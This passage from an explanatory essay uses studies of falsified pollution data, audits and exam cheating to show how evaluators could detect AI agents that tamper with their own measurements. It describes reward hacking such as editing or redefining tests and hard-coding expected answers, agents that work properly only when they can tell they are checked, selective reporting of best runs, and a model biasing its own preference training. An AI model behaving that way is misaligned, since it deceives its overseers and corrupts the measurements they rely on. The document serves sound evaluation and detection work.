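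In the key regions, 64 percent of the reported change would have been −0.33, but the satellite recorded no fall. This gap fits the incentive to cheat, since the stricter limit was harder to meet. However, the reported change in the key regions is very uncertain. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the shortfall is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the contrast between the regions is suggestive but not conclusive.

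Karplus and colleagues found no sign that other factories nearby had increased their emissions. They could not rule out that plants had shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would make the reported figures misleading even if every reading was correct. They also found that plants in key regions often reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days. But the plants in those regions admitted breaking the new limit in about half of the hours they reported, so if they were falsifying data, they were not doing it everywhere or all the time.

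The researchers also ran a placebo test that treated July 2015 as the date the new limits took effect. Neither source showed a significant change, but the satellite estimate was −0.129 with a standard error of 0.154, so the test was too imprecise to offer much reassurance.

### Distant outcomes for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a satellite would be a later consequence of its work that somebody else records. The agent should be able to affect that record only by doing the job well or badly, and the record, like any independent sensor, should never be used to calculate the agent's reward. Hidden tests check a particular piece of work more precisely, but a later outcome is harder for the agent to tamper with.

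Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for bug fixes that pass unit tests. Three months later, the company could use support records that the agent cannot access to check how many of the bugs customers had complained about again. Say that complaints recur for 5 percent of honest fixes and for 30 percent of fixes where the agent tampered with the tests. If the agent starts tampering with one fix in ten, the overall rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. The company would need about 1,500 fixes from before the change and 1,500 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. A large team of agents could produce that many quickly, but the company would still have to wait three months for the complaints.

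Customers wouldn't complain about faults they don't notice, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. Their complaints would also give little indication of which fixes involved tampering. Automatic crash reports are faster and more plentiful, but they come from software the agent writes, so the agent could reduce their number by making the program hide its errors instead of fixing them.

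A second example is an agent that runs a data centre's cooling system. Its reward might depend on electricity meters attached to the cooling equipment, which report to the same control system that the agent operates. The agent cannot access the electricity company's own meter, which determines the monthly bill. If cooling uses 20 percent of the site's electricity and the agent reports a 5 percent saving in cooling electricity, the bill should fall by 1 percent.

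Suppose the bill still varies by 4 percent from month to month after the company has allowed for the weather and the amount of computing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving, if it is real, the company would need about 250 monthly bills from before the agent took over and 250 from after. At one site, that would take about 21 years before and 21 years after. A company with 250 similar sites would need only one month before and one month after if the errors at different sites were independent, but they would not be if the sites shared a heatwave.

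The company could not use the bill to detect tampering that lasted only a few hours, or to identify which meter was false. The bill also has the weakness Yang found in the pollution study. If the agent shifted work from metered chillers to unmetered fans, the meters would correctly record a saving on the chillers, but the bill would not fall. From the bill alone, the company could not tell whether the agent had gamed the measurement in this way or falsified it.

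Before relying on a distant outcome, the company should check that it responds to a real improvement. It could install more efficient chillers at some of its sites and see whether the energy bills there fall by the expected amount. If they don't, a bill that stays the same after the agent reports an improvement is no evidence against the agent. The company must also not estimate the outcome from the agent's own data. A model that predicted customer complaints from test results would carry over any false results, just as satellite estimates calibrated to falsified stations would.

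## What can be learned by changing when or how the agent is measured?

If readings jump on the day an agent loses control of its sensor, and the outcome does not change, the earlier readings were probably false. An investigator can wait for such a date or create a similar change by choosing at random which results to check. Random checks give stronger evidence because the checked and unchecked results should differ only in whether they were checked. However, an agent that knows when a check is coming can behave well only during the check.

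### When China automated its stations

China's central government ordered 74 heavily polluted cities to connect their monitoring stations to a real-time reporting system by 1 January 2013, and another 116 by 1 January 2014. Until then, local bureaus had submitted their own figures. Greenstone and colleagues found the date of the switch for 123 of these cities, which had 654 stations with readings from before and after it.

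They used regression discontinuity in time, which compares readings just before and just after the date on which the measuring system changed. In simplified form, their equation is

reading = *β*₁ × after + *β*₂ × days + *β*₃ × (after × days) + station + month + weather + error

"After" is 1 from the day of the switch and 0 before it. "Days" counts the days since the switch and is negative before it. The equation fits one line to the earlier readings, with slope *β*₂, and another to the later ones, with slope *β*₂ + *β*₃. The jump, *β*₁, is the vertical distance between the two lines on the day of the switch. If the first line reaches 85 micrograms per cubic metre that day and the second starts at 120, *β*₁ is 35. A slow improvement in the air would tilt the lines without creating a jump.

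The station term works as it did in Fisman and colleagues' regression. The month term removes the usual differences between months, and the weather terms cover temperature, rain, humidity and wind. The researchers first subtracted what these terms predict from each reading, then fitted the two lines to what was left, giving the most weight to days close to the switch.

Reported PM10 jumped by 34.9 micrograms (standard error 5.8). The study's headline figure of 35 percent divides that jump by the average reading after automation, 99.5. Relative to the average before automation, about 84, the rise was just over 40 percent. The 34.9 figure is an adjusted estimate that uses readings from up to 263 days on either side of the switch, so it relies heavily on accounting for the seasons correctly. But an unadjusted estimate with a window of only 109 days gave almost the same jump, 34.7, though with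 a larger standard error of 10.7.

The stations kept their existing PM10 instruments and methods, so the jump did not come from new instruments that read higher. The government did buy new equipment, but for PM2.5, carbon monoxide and ozone. For PM10, the change was in who could interfere with the figures on their way to the ministry.

One rule for calculating PM10 did change. A daily average now required 20 valid hours instead of 12, which made it harder to leave out the dirtiest part of a day. To test whether this rule alone caused the jump, the researchers looked at stations that had few missing readings in the year before the switch. The jump was 56 micrograms among stations missing no more than 10 percent of readings, and 27 to 37 micrograms with looser cut-offs of 15 to 30 percent. The stricter rule therefore can't explain most of the jump.

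AOD, the satellite measure of how much sunlight particles block, did not jump. The adjusted estimate of the change was −0.005 (standard error 0.021), against an average AOD of about 0.55. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AOD again tracked the ground readings poorly. Even after automation, the correlation between the two was only 0.12 once adjusted for weather, date and lasting differences between stations. It helps that the weather didn't change abruptly at the switch either, and that the US monitors in five cities showed no significant jump.

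Other pollutants, which officials had less reason to falsify, provide a rough placebo test. Sulphur dioxide showed no significant jump. Nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 parts per billion from an average of about 20, a smaller proportional rise than PM10's, but one that still needs an explanation. Officials may have lowered all their figures out of habit, or something besides tampering may have changed.

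### Which cities, and who chose the date?

The researchers also estimated the jump separately for each of 74 cities without long gaps in their data. The jump was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities and significantly positive in 33, compared with about two expected by chance. In 12 cities the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms. At one station in Zhuzhou, Hunan, reported PM10 averaged about 11 micrograms before automation and was several times higher afterward. At a Beijing station the readings hardly changed.

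A finding about a single city is less reliable than the national average, because all of a city's stations made the switch on the same day and shared the same weather. A long smog that began that week could be mistaken for years of under-reporting. Another 49 cities had reported no PM10 for more than two months before the switch, so the readings the method most needs are missing.

Cities could switch before their deadline, and half of those in the first wave did. A city that had been underreporting pollution could have switched just before a seasonal fall, which would have cancelled some of the jump. Greenstone and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, since the central government had chosen that date. The jump was larger in these cities, at 57 micrograms. Early switchers may have timed the change to hide part of the jump, or cities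 with honest data may have had less reason to delay.

Using the deadline creates a different problem, because the cities in each wave then share a single date. Anything else that happened across China on 1 January 2013 would look like an effect of automation. To address this, the researchers matched stations that were automated that day with the nearest stations that would not be automated until a year later. Over the following year, reported PM10 rose by 27 to 38 percent more at the automated stations. Readings from the two groups had moved roughly together in the six months before. A national smog or a new national policy would have affected both groups, so neither can easily explain the difference.

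The method can miss tampering in two ways. Officials who knew the date of the switch could have phased out their false readings over the previous year, which would show up as a slope instead of a jump. Tampering that continues after the switch affects both sides of the comparison. In 2016, officials in Xi'an blocked a sensor with cotton yarn when its readings were already going straight to the ministry.

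An AI developer could copy this design by moving an agent's tests to a machine that the agent cannot reach, while keeping the tests the same. If the pass rate fell when the tests moved, the earlier scores would be suspect. But developers often update the model, the tools and the tasks at the same time, and any of these could change the pass rate, whereas air pollution researchers could assume that the air itself did not change abruptly on 1 January.

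### Monitors that run one day in six

Many US air pollution monitors draw air through a filter that someone must collect and take to a laboratory. By a 1993 estimate, running one cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and about $21,000 with sampling every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. Local governments have a strong reason to look at the sampling calendar, which the EPA publishes in advance, because a county that breaks the federal limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose highway funding.

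Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine pollution on the five days out of every six when the monitors were off. The data cover 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, and the satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning whether or not the monitors were running. The comparison needs few adjustments because almost nothing else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle. Over 42 days, a monitor on this schedule runs once on each day of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends cancel out.

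Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's average PM2.5 in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean.

Zou also checked sites where nobody had a reason to act on the calendar. There was no gap around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors of hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the six-day calendar but were not used to enforce a limit. At 490 sites that the authorities later closed, the gap had been about 2.1 percent. It disappeared after the closure, when the calendar still existed but no longer showed when a monitor was running.

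After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on its former monitoring days and changed little on other days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting their emissions on monitored days, not just moving them to the next day. Local governments may have helped coordinate this. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely than on unmonitored days to issue public warnings urging people to drive less and save energy. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which typically run at about 60 percent of capacity and can probably reschedule work more easily than a power station.

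None of this is measurement tampering. The filters could be accurate, and the air really was cleaner on the days they sampled. The mistake was inferring from those days that the air was just as clean the rest of the year.

### Telling a brief clean-up from a false reading

Official figures alone can't distinguish the two, because both make the agent look better than it usually is. An independent sensor can distinguish them if it runs on both watched and unwatched days. The table shows what to expect in each case if the watched days are otherwise typical.

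| What the agent does | Independent sensor on watched days, compared with unwatched | Official reading on watched days, compared with the independent sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same every day | No difference | Agrees |
| Falsifies the reading | No difference | Too low |
| Cleans up only when watched | Lower | Agrees |

An agent can both clean up and falsify readings on watched days. If the independent sensor is 4 percent lower on those days and the official reading is another 6 percent below that, the 4 percent measures the clean-up and the 6 percent measures the falsification. Zou's comparison covers only the middle column, so it shows that real clean-ups happened but does not rule out that some sites also tampered with their filters.

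The middle column is informative only if the independent sensor would detect a clean-up. The satellite Zou used measured squares 10 kilometres across, so it would have missed a clean-up limited to a single street.

AI developers can easily get the equivalent of Zou's satellite for tasks such as coding, where the agent leaves behind work that somebody can examine later. They could save the work from every run and afterwards score a random sample, including runs that the agent had reason to think nobody would check. If the work was worse in those runs, the agent was adjusting its effort to whether it expected to be checked. If the work was equally good in both kinds of run but the recorded scores were too high, something had corrupted the scores.

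A more secure sensor stops false readings, but it doesn't help with an agent that works properly only when watched. For that problem, Zou considers random schedules in air pollution monitoring, but notes that the filters need fieldwork planned in advance, so local polluters might find out the dates. More frequent monitoring also seems to help. At sites monitored every third day, the difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3 percent and not statistically significant.

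### Random rechecks in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Until 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

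Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a reform on 473 plants, which they randomly divided into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

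Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just under the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' readings of chimney particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of chimney particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
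| Excess of auditors' readings within the limit over engineers', all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants. Plants also cut their real pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

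The rechecks also showed that the cluster of readings just under the limit did not come from factories controlling their emissions precisely, which the cluster alone could not rule out. If it had, the engineers should have found the same cluster, and they did not.

Some of the discrepancy could still come from factories running their filters only while the auditor was there, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and the engineers did not. But this can't easily explain why auditors reported higher pollution under the reform, since factories in it had at least as much reason to clean up for a visit. Duflo and colleagues also found that auditors who worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the reform, so the reform had not simply selected more honest auditors.

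The experiment can't show how much the rechecks achieved alone, because the reformed plants got all the changes as a package. The accuracy bonus probably mattered, since reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others when it began. That estimate depends on a change over time, not on random assignment, so it needs the same caution as the Chinese automation study.

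### Giving an AI agent a sealed sensor at random

For each episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task by the AI agent, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether the ordinary sensor or a sealed one will measure the result. The agent cannot influence the sealed sensor. If the sensors are equally strict and the agent does not tamper, the two groups of episodes should have the same success rate apart from luck.

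Suppose the agent succeeds in 70 percent of episodes by the ordinary sensor and 60 percent by the sealed one. The number of episodes needed in each group, or arm, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a difference must exceed in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for 80 percent of such experiments to exceed it. With rates of 0.7 and 0.6,

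*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 350

The evaluator therefore needs about 350 episodes per arm, or 700 in total. If the true rates are as supposed, one in seven of the successes the ordinary sensor reports is false. The experiment would measure that share only roughly, because an observed difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Detecting a smaller drop, from 70 to 68 percent, would take about 8,400 episodes per arm.

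These numbers are for independent episodes. If agents work in teams of ten and share their tricks, the evaluator should assign whole teams to one sensor or the other. If results within a team have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from about 350 episodes per arm to about 990.

Making the sensors equally strict is harder. Hidden tests are often more demanding than the visible ones they replace. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long projects and found that strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, while weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The benchmark treats this gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is more careful and does not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as evidence of reward hacking in itself. Its monitor flags only programs that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers designed to pass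 them. Without some such rule, a weak but honest model could appear to be cheating.

An evaluator could run an agent known to be honest through both arms and subtract its drop from the suspect's, but this takes many episodes. If the honest agent fell from 70 to 64 percent and the suspect from 70 to 60, detecting the 4-point difference between their drops would take about 4,400 episodes in each of four groups. The evaluator would need fewer episodes if they kept the questions the same and changed only what the agent can do to them, just as the Chinese stations kept their PM10 instruments.

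*ImpossibleBench* (2025) varied whether coding agents could edit their tests, only read them, or not see them at all. The tests contradicted the task instructions, so an agent that passed must have cheated. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable versions of the tasks, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. An evaluator who compared scores with visible and hidden tests would wrongly count that drop in performance as tampering.

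Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and restored honest performance. This was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by changing the tests. Some agents still cheated by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, or by redefining "equal" in their code so that every comparison succeeded.

For software, both arms should let the agent see, run and edit the same tests. The ordinary arm takes its score from the agent's copy of the tests, while the sealed arm uses a strict evaluator like Hu and colleagues' to run a clean copy. Stored answers would pass in both arms, so any difference in scores comes from interference with the scoring.

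Software also allows a shortcut, which is to score the same program twice. If one in seven reported successes is false, rescoring 20 of them with clean tests has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. Random assignment is more useful when nobody can repeat the measurement. For example, if an agent develops a new alloy and the strength test destroys the sample, each sample can go to either the testing machine that the agent operates or an outside laboratory, but not both. The evaluator cannot know what the other test would have found for a particular sample, but can still compare the two groups' average results.

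### If the agent can tell the arms apart

An agent that recognises when the sealed sensor is in use can work honestly in those episodes and tamper in the rest. How well this hides the tampering depends on why the agent tampers.

An agent might be able to solve 70 percent of its tasks honestly but save effort by solving only 60 percent and faking another 10 percent. If it can't tell which sensor is in use, its success rate is 70 percent with the ordinary sensor and 60 percent with the sealed one. If it can tell, it makes the extra effort whenever the sensor is sealed, so both rates are 70 percent. The experiment then shows no difference, even though one in seven successes recorded by the ordinary sensor is false. An agent that fakes results because it can't solve the tasks will do worse with the sealed sensor even if it recognises that sensor. A null result is therefore better evidence against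 tampering on tasks that are too hard for the agent than on tasks that are only tedious.

Gujarat's auditors were in the first position, since they knew which plants were in the reformed system and could have measured correctly at any of them. If the researchers had rechecked only those plants, the auditors would have looked fairly honest. The researchers discovered the scale of the problem by also rechecking plants in the old system without warning. Likewise, an evaluator should secretly recheck some ordinary episodes wherever a second measurement is possible.

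The best way to keep an agent from recognising its arm is to assign the arm at random after the agent has finished, so that there is no assignment to discover while it works. This works for submitted code and for the alloy samples, provided that the agent can't see where a sample is going before handing it over. It doesn't work for an agent that runs a boiler, because a sensor has to measure the emissions while the agent is acting. In that case, the evaluator has to assign the sensor beforehand and make sure that its response time, file names and instructions don't reveal the assignment. Small clues can matter, as a single added line about a benchmark did for Claude Fable 5.2 in peralice's study.

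An evaluator can also check whether the agent could tell sealed episodes from ordinary ones. If it couldn't, it should attempt to tamper equally often in both, even though the attempts succeed only in the ordinary ones. If it edited the test files in 12 percent of 350 ordinary episodes but only 2 percent of 350 sealed ones, the difference would be more than five standard errors, and the agent could almost certainly tell them apart. Equal rates are less conclusive, because the logs may not record the more skilful attempts.

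Knowledge can also spread from one arm to the other. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that auditors who had recently been through a recheck became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected rechecks. Agents that share a memory or a message board could learn about sealed sensors in the same way. This might make them more honest everywhere for a while, but it would shrink the difference between the arms that the experiment relies on.

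Rechecks will deter an agent only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Suppose a success earns one point and the evaluator rechecks 20 percent of episodes. If a caught agent merely gets no points, faking a task it can't solve earns 0.8 points on average, while giving up earns none. Giving up becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds four points. The agents in OpenAI's July incident expected no such penalty.

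## Do the readings themselves look invented?

An investigator can sometimes recognise invented readings without a second sensor, because people who make up numbers rarely reproduce the digits, noise and repetitions of real data. Tests for these errors are easy to run but mostly catch careless fabrication. They work poorly against a suspect who tampers with a real instrument, and an AI agent can easily write a program that produces convincing random numbers.

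### Last digits

If a station reports PM10 to the nearest microgram and its readings range over a few hundred micrograms, the last digit carries almost no information about the pollution. A reading of 143 is about as likely as 144 or 147, so each digit from 0 to 9 should come last in about a tenth of the readings. Someone who invents readings may favour some digits without noticing.

The usual check is a chi-squared test. For each digit, the investigator squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Suppose that 80 of 500 readings end in 0 and the other 420 are spread evenly, about 46.7 for each digit. The expected count is 50, so the total is

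(80 − 50)²/50 + 9 × (46.7 − 50)²/50 ≈ 18 + 2 = 20

If all ten digits were equally likely, the total would exceed 16.9 only 5 percent of the time, so the test flags the station.

An honest observer who rounds one reading in 15 to the nearest ten would produce the same result. On average, rounding would make about 33 of the 500 readings end in 0. The other 467 would be spread evenly over all ten digits, adding about 47 more zeros, for a total of 80. Instruments can cause worse patterns. For example, a display that moves in steps of 2 never shows an odd number, and would give a chi-squared value of 500. The investigator should therefore run a placebo test on the same kind of instrument in a place where nobody gains from a low reading. If zeros are just as common there, they probably come from rounding.

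The test also needs many readings that vary widely. With 100 readings in the same proportions, the chi-squared value would be only 4. Many scores that AI agents earn are unsuitable for the test, however many there are. For example, a percentage score on a 40-question exam is always a multiple of 2.5, so to one decimal place it can end only in 0 or 5.

Altering real readings usually leaves no trace in the last digits. An official who subtracts 7 from every reading changes every last digit, but the digits stay evenly spread.

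### First digits and Beijing's pollution index

First digits are not evenly spread in many kinds of data. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* as

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

By this formula, 30.1 percent of numbers start with 1, 17.6 percent with 2, and only 4.6 percent with 9. This is because a quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200, but grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000. If its values are spread over several powers of ten, more of them will start with 1 than with any other digit. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) lists economic records, scientific measurements and population statistics among the data that follow the law. Data confined to a narrow range do not follow it. For example, if an agent's test scores are all between 70 and 95 percent, none will start with 1.

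Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, compared the first digits of Beijing's daily pollution index with Benford's law, using data from the end of 2007 to March 2013. Stoerk calculated a chi-squared value over a moving 60-day window for both the official data and the US embassy's readings. The official data fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely afterwards. The embassy data fitted well throughout, so Stoerk concluded that the pollution had not changed and that misreporting had probably stopped.

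The method could detect misreporting in Beijing only because the reward threshold happened to be 100. Lowering an index of 104 to 98 changes the first digit from 1 to 9. But as a PM10 concentration, the same threshold is 150 micrograms per cubic meter, and lowering a reading from 155 to 145 leaves the first digit unchanged.

A bigger problem is that the city changed the definition of its index on 31 December 2012, when the fit improved. The old index might have failed the test even with genuine data. In a hypothetical city whose PM10 follows a lognormal curve with a median of 110 micrograms and 95 percent of days between 37 and 323, the old conversion table would give about 64 percent of days an index starting with 5 to 9, compared with 30 percent under Benford's law. Only about 2 percent would start with 2, instead of 17.6 percent. The new index included PM2.5, and that alone could have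 improved the fit by spreading the values more widely. The embassy data can't rule this out, because the embassy did not change its index at the same time.

Stoerk's other evidence is stronger. Before 2013, the official data had a shortage of days with an index just above 100, and the embassy data did not. The old conversion table can't explain this, because PM10 determined nearly all the index values near 100, and each index point covers the same range of PM10 concentrations on both sides of 100. The evidence for misreporting in Beijing therefore rests mainly on this shortage, and the first digits add little.

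Stoerk acknowledges that a first-digit test, like a discontinuity test, would miss a shift in the whole distribution. Readings that follow Benford's law still follow it after they are all multiplied by the same number, so an agent that slowed the clock would pass the first-digit test.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026), which tests the numbers inside language models, warns that chi-squared tests then reject the law over negligible deviations. If 31.1 percent of 100,000 running times started with 1, instead of the 30.1 percent that the law predicts, and the other digits were all slightly rarer in proportion, the chi-squared value would be about 47, compared with a critical value of 15.5. An investigator should look at the size of a deviation as well as its statistical significance.

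### Readings that repeat or vary too little

A disconnected sensor may go on reporting its last value. Suppose a station's hourly readings are in whole micrograms, and the change from one hour to the next has a standard deviation of 10. Each reading then has about a 4 percent chance of repeating the previous one. If the changes are independent, five identical readings in a row should occur about once in 45 years. A run that long needs an explanation, but a broken sensor is at least as likely as tampering, and some software fills gaps by repeating the last valid reading.

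Somebody might instead copy a clean day's readings over a dirty day's. An investigator can check for this by comparing every 24-hour sequence with every other. Because the weather varies, two sequences would almost never match exactly by chance, but a station that sends the same file twice would also produce a match.

Repetition means much less when the measurement has no noise, as when an agent reruns unit tests on unchanged code.

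Too little variation is suspicious when the investigator knows how much noise to expect. If an evaluator draws 400 new questions for each test, the scores of a model that is 80 percent accurate should have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If 30 reported scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the chance of genuine scores having such a small spread is less than one in 50,000. This test would be misleading if the evaluator reused the same questions, because the choice of questions would no longer make the scores vary.

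Measurements of related quantities can also agree too well. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write a script to simulate readings from an electrical circuit, and compared the results with a real experiment. In the experiment, the voltage, current and resistance disagreed by about 0.006 ohms, as expected from imperfect instruments, but in the simulated data they disagreed by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error. The script had probably calculated one quantity from the others. This is a very clear sign of fabrication, but a model that had information about the check could remove the sign with a line of code that gives each quantity its own noise.

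### Have digit tests caught language models?

Researchers have had mixed results using digit tests on medical data that language models made up. In an early case that AI Scholar describes, two researchers screened a fake eye-surgery dataset. The eye-imaging values passed the digit test, but some participants' ages clustered in an extremely unlikely way.

In a larger experiment, described in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye disease. Their 304 forensic tests found 103 signs of fabrication, but only seven were repetitive patterns in the last digits. Simpler mistakes were more common, such as first visits at weekends and patients whose names did not match their sex.

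The researchers then built a version of the model with detailed instructions for evading the checks. Only 14 of the 304 tests on its 12 datasets flagged a problem, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at evading the checks.

First-digit tests may do particularly badly, because a model that invents readings might produce first digits that look natural. Shao and colleagues found that a large collection of training text follows Benford's law, and that six open models wrote too many small digits when answering arithmetic questions. All ten digits were equally common in the right answers, but 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits that one of the models, Mistral-7B, wrote. When Mistral-7B made a mistake, its first wrong digit followed Benford's law closely.

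The same habit could also make some last digits more common than others, but the effect is small. If 12 percent of last digits were 1 and the others were equally common, a chi-squared test would need about 3,500 readings for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

None of these experiments involved an agent falsifying sensor readings to earn a reward. Such an agent would also have easier options than making up each digit itself, like drawing numbers from a random number generator or adding a little noise to yesterday's real readings.

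### Improbable answers and gains that vanish

Looking for several signs of fabrication at once can be much more effective than any single test. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) did this to find Chicago teachers who had cheated on their pupils' multiple-choice exams. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave from 1993 to 2000. Their method ranks each class against all the others, so it needs data from honest classrooms but no independent sensor.

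The first sign was a large rise in scores that disappeared the next year. With each class's average gain ranked from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), they calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class whose gain ranked 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next would score 1.81, compared with 1.15 if the next year's gain had ranked 0.5.

The second sign was an unlikely pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in answers to the same few questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt looked for the block of identical answers that was least likely to occur by chance, given the pupils' other results and backgrounds. They also checked how similar the answers were across the whole exam, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils had missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

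In most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, large temporary gains were far more common than this weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

In 2002 the Chicago school system let the researchers check their predictions by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the original exam. The table shows average gains since the previous year, in points on the exam's standard scale. A typical class in the city gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths.

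| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

A lack of effort on the retest can't explain most of the drop in the suspected classrooms. Pupils may not try as hard on a retest that doesn't count for them, as The Chicago Reporter points out, but in randomly chosen classrooms the average gain fell only from 14.5 to 12.2 points. Luck on the first test can't explain the drop either, since the classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all their gains.

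The method missed a lot of mild cheating. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to simulate a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, they caught only 4 percent of cases. When the simulated teacher corrected six answers for half the class, they caught somewhat more than half of cases, but only 34 percent if the changes were scattered through the exam. They wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated good teachers who honestly raised scores by six questions for half the class.

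Identical answers are weaker evidence of cheating by AI agents than by pupils. Two pupils who make the same ten unusual mistakes have probably copied, but two copies of the same model may make them because they have the same training. An investigator would need to know how often copies of that model agree when they can't cheat. The test for vanishing gains is easier to adapt to AI agents. If an agent's score rises sharply on one set of questions and falls back on a new set of equal difficulty, the rise did not reflect a lasting improvement.

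### Leaving out the bad hours

Selective omission can defeat all of these digit and noise tests because the remaining readings are real. For example, under the 12-hour rule that applied before automatic reporting, a Chinese city might have had a PM10 concentration of 120 micrograms per cubic meter for half of a day and 240 for the other half. The true average would be 180, over the limit of 150. If the city dropped the 12 dirtiest hours, the average would be 120 and the day would count as clean.

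Under the later 20-hour rule, the city could drop only four of the dirty hours, and the average would be

(12 × 120 + 8 × 240) / 20 = 168

which is still over the limit. But the rule does not stop omission from hiding a near miss. If every hour had been 20 micrograms cleaner, dropping four hours would have lowered the average from 160 to 148. Greenstone and colleagues report that the minimum also rose from 5 days to 27 for a monthly average and from 60 days to 324 for an annual one. Under the old annual rule, a city could have left out five-sixths of the year.

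An investigator can look for omission by checking the reading just before each gap. If gaps are unrelated to pollution, about half of them should follow a reading above the station's median. Suppose 30 of 40 gaps do. That is 10 more than expected, or 3.2 standard errors if the gaps are independent. The cause could still be innocent, since heavy smog can clog a filter or exceed an instrument's range.

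An AI agent can do something similar by reporting only its best results. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of ten honest attempts will be about 3 points above the true average. The evaluator can prevent this by recording every attempt where the agent can't delete it.

### A model that biases its own training data

Companies often train language models on preference data. People choose the better of two responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that the model being trained can bias this process through the responses it generates. If its good responses promote a brand and its poor ones don't, people will choose the promotional ones for their quality, and training may reinforce the promotion too. This is not quite measurement tampering, because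 people correctly report which response is better.

For their main experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a small model to respond in one of two ways whenever a prompt contained the words "can you". They meant about half of its responses to be helpful and keep mentioning AI, and the rest to be poor and not mention it. After further training on the resulting preferences, the share of all responses that mentioned AI rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent.

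To detect this, the researchers looked for two clusters of responses with unequal rewards. They sampled 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and used a language model to turn every response into a list of numbers. For each prompt, they used half of the responses to find the combination of those numbers that best separated high rewards from low ones. They then calculated the same combination for the other half and applied a dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak.

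The dip test gave a p-value below 0.01 for 50 prompts with the tampering model and for two of 200 with an ordinary model. Chance would produce two, so the test clearly responded to something in the tampering model. It was worse at identifying which prompts contained the trigger. Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning it would rank a random prompt with the trigger above a random one without it 74 percent of the time.

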